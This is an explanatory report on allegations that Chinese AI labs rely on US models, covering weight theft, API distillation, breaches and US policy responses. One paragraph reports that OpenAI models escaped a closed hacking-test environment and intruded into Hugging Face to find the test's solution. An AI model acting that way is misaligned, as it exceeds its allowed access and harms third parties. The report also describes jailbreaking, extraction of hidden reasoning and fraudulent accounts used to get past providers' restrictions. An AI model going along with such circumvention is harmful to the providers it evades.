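# Do Chinese AI labs depend on stolen US models? Weight theft, distillation and training recipes

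## What can be taken from an AI lab, and what "stolen" means

Several Chinese companies build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that come fairly close in ability to the best American ones. Analysts measure the capability gap, or how far the best Chinese models trail the best US ones, in months or in points on an index. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, US officials and AI companies have increasingly attributed the closeness to theft. The charge of theft covers very different acts. A thief might copy the file that makes up a model. A rival might open accounts with an American company, collect its model's answers and train on them. Or an employee might tell a competitor how the company trains its models.

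The allegations involve four American developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, that is, training on their outputs, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). DeepSeek makes the V3 and R1 models, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. MiniMax makes models under its own name, StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, makes Step, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. All six have published open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, while the American companies don't release the weights of their flagship models.

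### How a lab makes a model and sells it

A model starts as a very long list of random numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, including much of the public internet. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one), and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, which hold everything the model has learned.

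Post-training covers the later stages, which teach skills and behaviour. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, singles out two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts hard problems and is rewarded when it succeeds, which makes the successful strategies more likely next time. A sum is easy to check, but the developer needs a second, capable model as a grader to check that a large program still works in every respect after translation into another coding language. Many models now write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer.

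Much of the material for these stages is now synthetic data, which developers make by having existing models write problems, worked solutions and critiques, and then filtering the results. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes synthetic data as arguably the most useful everyday method for improving a model. A model's training recipe is the set of methods, settings and data-making procedures used across all these stages.

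Then the company sells access. Customers use an app or connect their own programs through an API, which takes requests and returns replies. Providers count alleged distillation in exchanges, each made up of one request and its reply. The weights stay on the servers of the provider or its cloud partner.

### What each asset gives its holder

Whoever copies a model's weights has a working model straight away. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), they need only enough computing power to run it and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which they might infer from the weights themselves. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent. Those models are long obsolete, but the gap between the two costs explains why labs guard the weights so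 closely. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, for instance to remove its refusals. They do not get a full account of how to make the next model, although the weights may reveal some of the methods used to make the current one.

Stolen methods and code can help a rival build better models, but they don't give it a finished model to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, excluding weights and raw datasets. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well. A rival that obtained it before publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to use it. Insights also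 leak more easily than weights, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while a colleague can explain some valuable ideas in a phone call.

The same report shows how better methods can reduce the need for hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly 2.8 each year. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A lab whose methods are three times as efficient as its rival's gets as much from 10,000 chips as the rival gets from 30,000.

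Datasets come somewhere in between. RAND pointed out in 2024 that much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so a lab has less exclusive control over it. Problems that experts wrote for one lab, or a large filtered set of synthetic solutions, are more exclusive, and a rival with chips and a decent pre-trained model could train on them the day it got them. The pipeline that made the synthetic set, with its prompts, filters and graders, stays useful for longer because its holder can produce new data whenever a better model becomes available, but it is useless without a capable model to run in it.

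Outputs are the one asset that requires no break-in, since the company sells them. CNAS lists four ways a lab can use a stronger model: have it write training examples, extract its chains of thought and train on them, have it clean an existing dataset, or have it grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. American developers often hide the full chain of thought to prevent others from training on it, and outsiders try to extract it with specially built prompts. In every case the buyer gets only data, and still needs a pre-trained model of its own, chips to train it on and people who know how to mix the new data in. Interconnects mentions many cases in which training on another model's outputs made a model worse.

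### Two things that go by the name of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The word "outputs" hides a technical difference. Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.95 to "Canberra", 0.03 to "Sydney" and the rest to everything else. In the technique that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced in 2015, the student sees this whole list and learns to match it. In its basic form that means minimising

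$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where v runs over the vocabulary, p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and p_S the student's. An API customer normally receives only text, that is, the single token v* that the teacher happened to draw. The student then minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_S(v^*)$$

If the teacher draws tokens according to its own probabilities, the average of the second quantity over many draws equals the first. Training on text therefore teaches the student the same thing, but with more noise. A student that sees only text needs many samples to learn that "Sydney" was the second most likely answer, which the full list of probabilities shows directly.

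Interconnects concludes that Hinton's version of distillation is not possible through an API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, similarly notes in *Adversarial Distillation* that a company distilling its own model may use the teacher's probabilities and internal activations, while outsiders often have only its outputs.

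Reinforcement learning also limits how much a student model can take from a teacher. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and Interconnects notes that generating them takes most of the computing. A teacher can grade those attempts but can't make them for the student. A student trained on a teacher's text also doesn't receive any of the teacher's weights, because its developer trains the student's own weights to imitate the teacher.

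### Three claims in one charge

The popular charge contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. The weights claim is that Chinese models are, or contain, stolen US weights. A traced break-in or a close match between two models' weights would support it. The distillation claim is that Chinese labs train on US models' outputs on a large scale. The most important evidence for this is the providers' usage records and whatever the Chinese labs have written about their own methods. The dependence claim is that Chinese labs could not keep up without this training. This claim is a counterfactual and by far the hardest to test. As CNAS concedes, measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and no outside analyst has what is needed to do that.

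Chinese labs could distil US models without depending on them. CNAS argues that firms in a cutthroat market would hardly run such elaborate distillation campaigns if the results were not worth the effort. That is a fair argument that distillation is useful, but it does not show that distillation is necessary, because firms also do things on a large scale when they are merely cheaper than the alternative. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory goes further, asserting that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Interconnects doubts that it is a crucial factor even in their post-training. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published by Just Security a few months before the advisory, favours sanctions against the labs but acknowledges that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one of them.

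### The White House memo of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of executive departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Alper and Khanna reported for Reuters that he described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems" by foreign entities "principally based in China". He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model past its maker's restrictions.

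This is the distillation claim. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, Kratsios also wrote that the resulting products only appear to perform comparably, and on select benchmarks. That fits distillation but not weight theft, because a copied file performs exactly as the original does.

On X the same day, Kratsios used a stronger verb. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted his post about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns to steal American AI", and most of the press also wrote of stealing. Alper and Khanna's opening line referred to China stealing the labs' intellectual property. Semafor wrote of stealing the models' capabilities, which is close to the memo's wording. The headline of AFP's *China stealing US AI technology* (2026) is vaguer. A subheading in TechRadar's *'We will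 be taking action to protect American innovation'* described China as "allegedly stealing US AI models", which an ordinary reader would take to mean the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) went furthest from the memo's quoted wording. It described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, whereas Kratsios had described customers with false accounts. Some reporters were more careful. O'Brien, for the Associated Press, wrote of "exploitation", and Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described developers "improperly using" American models.

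A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memo. The passage CNAS quotes from the bill concerns "the unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities".

Claims about US companies can involve the same confusion. Anysphere made its coding model Composer 2 by further training the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is reuse of published weights, not distillation. Yet Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Composer 2 as an example of American companies distilling Chinese models, in answer to the charge against Chinese labs.

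### Breach of terms, trade secrets and hacking

Distillation is in itself a standard and lawful technique. The image-model company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom models by distillation. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built two early open chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, using text from GPT models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, states that distillation is not illegal. The American complaint therefore has to rest on more than the use of distillation, and there are several possible grounds for it.

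The plainest meaning of "stolen" is breach of contract. API providers have long banned customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic also restricts access by region. A customer who breaks these terms wrongs the provider, which can close the account or sue. Enforcement has been slack. According to Interconnects, American academics and open-model builders worried for years about the ban on building competing models, but no provider acted against the smaller groups.

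Trade-secret theft is acquiring, by improper means, information that its owner keeps confidential. Weights and unpublished code easily fit that description. Outputs fit it poorly because the owner sells them to the public, though a hidden chain of thought might fit better. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats the status of systematically extracted outputs as a novel legal question. It suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, may fit more directly, since the alleged campaigns used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. On that theory, the offence would be the way the labs gained access, and training on the outputs might still be lawful. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress criminalise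 intentional distillation in breach of terms, which suggests that he did not think existing law clearly did so.

"Adversarial distillation" has no agreed definition. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as distillation through covert or indirect access, often in violation of the developer's terms. CNAS also requires that the resulting model be for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction or direction. A French start-up that distilled Claude through fake accounts would fit the Forum's description but not CNAS's.

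American officials have since spoken of a line between distillation and theft. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), threatened Chinese firms with sanctions and with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The threat applied to distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which suggests that some do not. The same month, according to Reuters, Commerce officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where conduct did constitute such theft, but made no concrete commitments.

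## Case reports: known thefts and leaks of model weights

On 30 September 2026 Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for an account of their defences. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Alper's Reuters story, published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, quoted his warning that a Chinese theft of advanced weights could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click. She added that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but that few thefts of weights are publicly known.

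The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have answered Khanna publicly since. Members of Congress can get classified briefings, so his request for a list of thefts is weak evidence that he had not already seen one, although legislators sometimes ask for things they know to get them on the record.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models", which repeats the distillation claim. None of the five findings mentions stolen weights. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, so they would presumably have led with a theft of weights if they could have documented one in public. But the report also has a classified annex, where a theft that the government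 wanted to keep secret would belong.

### The Llama and Mistral leaks

Neither of the two best-known leaks of language-model weights involved China or a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who presumably was an approved researcher or got the files from one. The leak is beyond doubt, because many people downloaded and ran the models. Chinese labs could take a copy like everyone else, but the largest LLaMA model was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month as the leak. In July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses as well as research, so the leaked files soon lost any value they had from being restricted.

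In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only through an API. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The case is relevant to Chinese labs because it shows that a leaked model can be identified within days even under a new name.

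### Secrets taken from Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding's case is the best proven on the list, and it has a Chinese connection. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the Justice Department, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he secretly took roles at two Chinese technology companies, one of them his own.

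Those pages described Google's AI chips and the systems around them, including the network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Anyone who had them would know more about how to build and run the kind of data centre in which labs train models. This could be very useful to a country that has trouble buying American chips, but the pages contained no weights, so they would not give anyone a copy of Gemini. Ding's two companies were young start-ups, and neither is among the six that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused of distillation.

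OpenAI also lost secrets in a break-in early in 2023. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker took details of OpenAI's designs but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check for more than a year.

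### Break-ins at suppliers in 2025 and 2026

More recent intruders have mostly broken into companies that serve AI developers or host their work. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software OpenAI used on its developer platform. According to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*, the attacker took names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details of API customers. OpenAI found no sign that the intruder had affected anything outside Mixpanel, and the breach did not involve model weights.

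The Hugging Face breach looked like a more serious case, since so many developers keep their models there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they had been trying to solve an internal test of hacking ability and had escaped from their closed test environment to look for the solution.

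The two break-ins at Fireworks AI in October 2026 come closest to a theft of weights. Fireworks, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models for other businesses. It discovered the first break-in on 6 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that a well-known criminal group carried out this break-in for money and took billing information and access keys. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that in some cases the group also reached datasets and partly finished AI models.

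On 24 October somebody got into Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. This time, according to Greig, the intruder accessed datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, summarising the company's statement of 9 November, lists model weights among the compromised information. So one or both intruders probably accessed weights, though the accounts differ on the details and Fireworks has not identified the second intruder. It is not public whose weights they were. Fireworks' business is running open-weight models, so the private ones on its machines were most likely versions that customers had trained further for their own use. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it held the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

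The damage then spread to Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker used a key that Fireworks had exposed to copy session traces, records of coding agents at work. Most dated from 2025. A lab could train on such traces, so in principle this was a theft of training data. But the attacker used credentials found in the traces to get further into Cursor's systems and then planted a malicious extension in its marketplace, where it reached at most 5,000 users. This looks more like ordinary computer crime than a rival lab trying to catch up.

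### Google's warning of September 2026

Google's threat analysts saw attackers' targets shift during 2026. In February, Google reported frequent distillation attempts but no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, patient intruders who usually work for a state. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, found that both spies and extortion gangs had increasingly gone after proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The targets included AI companies as well as healthcare, government and military organisations that only use AI.

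*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a healthcare case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model and threatened to publish them unless they got a ransom. Extortionists similarly stole source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. The healthcare case is a model theft in the full sense, and investigators from Google's security firm Mandiant worked on it. But the thieves wanted money, and a healthcare organisation's own model is unlikely to help anyone build a rival to Claude.

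Google's Chinese example is a group it calls UNC6508, which looks for proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Infosecurity Magazine calls the group a Chinese nation-state actor. Gizmodo quotes Google's weaker claim that the group's targeting is "aligned with the strategic interests of the People's Republic of China", which could be true even if the Chinese state doesn't direct the group. None of these outlets reports that UNC6508 got into a frontier lab or took a frontier model's weights. If the group did obtain unpublished research, that would be evidence of Chinese spying on AI methods.

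Theft of access to models is more common than theft of weights. Thieves take over a company's account with a model provider, use the model or resell the access, and leave the company with the bill. Greig cites Mandiant cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. Mitchell reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Google attributes the takeovers to financially motivated groups in several regions. A lab could buy stolen accounts to distil a model, but this would not give it the weights.

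### Why theft is plausible all the same

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, still the standard treatment of how they could be stolen, lists 38 ways to attack a lab, in nine categories. The categories include stolen credentials, unauthorised code, physical access to the machines, compromised suppliers and human intelligence, which means bribing, threatening or planting staff. Several of the known cases fall into these categories. Ding and the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model were insiders, and one of the Fireworks intruders came in through a supplier.

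RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest kind of attacker a lab could probably keep out. It gave each kind of attacker a rough size and budget.

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably keep out | Upper end of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
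| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

As far as anyone has identified them, most of the thieves in the known cases belong in the first three rows, while the worry about China concerns the last two. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research and development behind frontier weights in the billions of dollars. If a stolen copy were worth only $1 billion to the thief, an operation costing $10 million would break even on average with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. This calculation is crude, because weights lose value quickly as better models appear and a thief still needs chips to run them. Even so, the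 operation looks worthwhile for a state unless the lab's defences are very good.

RAND thought in 2024 that no company could reach SL5, the top security level, without help from the national security agencies. Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, but said that standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. It also said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Under such a limit, a thief would need a long time to copy terabytes of data, and somebody might notice.

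Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage. The top ten also included hardware-based protection for weights while a model is running and tamper-resistant modules to store them. These high rankings suggest that labs don't yet have such protections in good order. The experts also consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. They were in a position to know, but the paper's summary doesn't cite particular incidents. Several of the authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs. They disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers look for its influence.

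### What the absence of cases proves

Nobody has publicly documented a Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights. How much this tells us depends on the chance that such a theft would have become known. Call this chance d. If we ignore false reports, then hearing of no case should change the odds that a theft took place as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = (1-d)\times\text{odds before}$$

If d, the chance that a theft would have left public evidence, is 0.9, then finding no evidence cuts the odds of a theft to a tenth of what they were. If d is 0.2, the odds fall only to four-fifths, and someone who already suspected a theft should still suspect it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it's a mistake to argue about "absence of evidence" in general. d is very different for weights that a thief keeps secret and for weights that a Chinese lab publishes under its own name.

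For a secret theft, d is probably low. The public learned of the Llama and Mistral leaks because the leakers posted the files, and an extortionist has to tell the victim what he has. An intelligence service that copied a model and kept it would do neither, and the victim might never notice. A victim that did notice could have good reasons to say nothing. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that many organisations try to keep incidents "under the radar" because they fear for their brand. A lab that loses its weights would also have to explain itself to investors and government customers, and investigators might ask it to keep quiet. OpenAI kept quiet about a smaller loss in 2023. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance, which suggests that labs often don't hear about each other's break-ins either.

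OpenAI and Anthropic would have a reason to disclose a theft of weights, because they have been eager to publicise distillation by Chinese companies and a proven theft would make their case much stronger. It would also make them look careless, whereas distillation suggests that their models are worth copying. But even if a lab wanted to hide a theft it had detected, many employees would know about it, and some would leave or talk to reporters, as happened with the OpenAI break-in. A detected theft could probably stay secret for a year or two, but it is harder to believe that several labs have each hidden one for much longer.

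Publishing a stolen model is far riskier than using it privately. OpenAI or Anthropic can download the Chinese companies' open weights, compare them with their own, and often recognise a copy even after further training. Mistral identified Miqu within days. A Chinese lab that released a relabelled American model would risk sanctions, a place on the Entity List and the loss of its foreign users. No American developer has publicly claimed to have found its weights in a Chinese release, although these releases have been coming out for years and the developers have strong reasons to check. This absence of cases is strong evidence against the weights claim for published models, but much weaker for models that a Chinese company offers only through an API, because outsiders cannot examine the weights.

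A lab might also keep stolen weights on its own servers and use them to train a new model. If it published only the new model, comparing weights would not reveal the theft. The distillation campaigns are evidence against this scenario. A lab that had Claude's weights could generate as much training text as its chips allowed, with the full list of probabilities for every token, and Anthropic could not stop it by closing accounts. It would have little need for the tens of thousands of proxy accounts that Kratsios described. If his description is right, the labs behind those accounts probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying.

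This inference is not conclusive. A lab that is short of chips may prefer to use a model running on the American company's chips rather than run a stolen copy on its own, and a lab with a stolen copy of last year's model would still want the outputs of this year's. A Chinese agency could also have stolen weights for its own purposes, such as hacking or intelligence analysis, without passing them on to a company. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but it would not explain why Qwen or Kimi is so good.

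## Usage records and intelligence: the distillation allegations

Weight theft may leave no public trace, but anyone who distils a model through its API has to send every request to the provider, whose servers log the account, the time and usually the text. The American companies therefore have direct evidence of who asked their models for what, and most of what the public knows about the distillation claim comes from them. US security agencies gave their own account in September 2026. Neither the companies nor the agencies have published the underlying records, so outsiders can judge the accusations only by their detail and consistency.

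### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's counts

OpenAI was the first to complain, saying soon after R1's release that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent" its access restrictions, according to Reuters' report in The News International. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically for distillation. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026), the purpose was to train the next generation of R1.

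If OpenAI is right about the code, it is good evidence of intent, since an ordinary customer has no reason to write software that harvests answers for training. But the press reports of the memo give no figure for how many answers were harvested.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, most of them about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked for harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted in order to teach its own models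 to steer away from censored topics.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June that the press reported two weeks later. Anthropic alleged over 28.8 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*) through almost 25,000 accounts (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

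These figures now look small. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, published the same month, gives one rough combined total for six companies.

| Company | Alleged volume | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No count reported | Since the release of R1 | OpenAI's memo, in The News International |
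| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not given | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Not given | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Not given | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Anthropic's June letter, in Constantin and Ofonagoro |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
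| Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| Six companies together | "Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" | Since at least late 2024 | NSA, CISA and FBI, September |

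The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If most of the 28.8 million exchanges took place in May and early June, the total would have had to grow by an average of a little over 2 million a day over the remaining eight weeks to reach 151 million by the end of July. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so the two counts are compatible. Either Alibaba's collecting grew a lot after the letter to the senators, or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

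Other American developers have made similar complaints. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in written testimony in April (Mahmood (2026)) that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

### From a log to a company's name

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Chinese labs that distil it get access through resellers and accounts in false names. To accuse a particular lab, Anthropic has to recognise that someone is collecting Claude's outputs to train a model, work out which accounts belong together, and connect them to a company.

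A single request rarely shows that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any consultant might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and matching timing then suggest that one operator runs the accounts.

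For the last step, Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the metadata of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The Moonshot match is strong evidence if Anthropic read the metadata correctly, because an unrelated reseller would have little reason to include details of Moonshot's senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. The roadmap adds little by itself, because many labs were building coding models at the time. The operators also moved nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which is more telling.

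Because of resellers, Anthropic's counts of each company's traffic are less certain than its identification of the companies. A reseller may serve several labs and many ordinary customers at once. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of the two pools Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic assigned all the traffic from such a pool to one company, it overcounted that company's use. It may also have missed a good deal of use, because SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such purchases never appear in Anthropic's logs as SenseTime's traffic. Anthropic has not said how it dealt with either problem, so the totals are best treated as rough estimates.

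### What the labs did with the answers

The counts also mix different uses of Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges. The exchanges it didn't save contributed nothing to Kimi's training, although they made Kimi look better than it was. Z.AI had roughly 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their systems for developing models.

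The number of exchanges per task varies. A person who asks for an essay makes one exchange, while a coding agent, which works step by step, may need hundreds to fix one program. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were mostly in coding and tool use, so they could represent far fewer than 13 million separate problems.

A provider usually cannot tell whether a customer trained on its replies, filtered them out or never looked at them. Anthropic saw more because some labs asked Claude to help with the training work. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows which versions received them. It is more cautious about Z.AI, writing that the lab "likely" used Claude's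 outputs throughout its training pipeline.

This makes it hard to believe that the labs collected the text for some other purpose. But Anthropic's logs cannot show how much the text improved the labs' models. Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but the report includes no results from that research.

In February, Anthropic nevertheless said publicly that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its description of the traffic does not establish that dependence.

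### What the security agencies added

The NSA, CISA and FBI had access to evidence that no provider has, possibly including intercepted communications or sources inside the labs. Their advisory also includes StepFun, which neither of Anthropic's reports accuses, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic does accuse. So the advisory is probably more than a summary of Anthropic's findings. But the agencies didn't say which statements came from intelligence and which from companies, so it is unclear how much of the companies' account the government has independently confirmed. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the investigation.

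The agencies linked some student models to specific teachers. They wrote that Moonshot took GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The Fable claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which covers misuse up to August 2026 and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable. The only lab it describes as trying to distil Fable is Z.AI, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. It describes Moonshot's relayed traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model. Perhaps Moonshot was the one case, perhaps it bought Fable transcripts that Anthropic could not trace, or perhaps the agencies were wrong.

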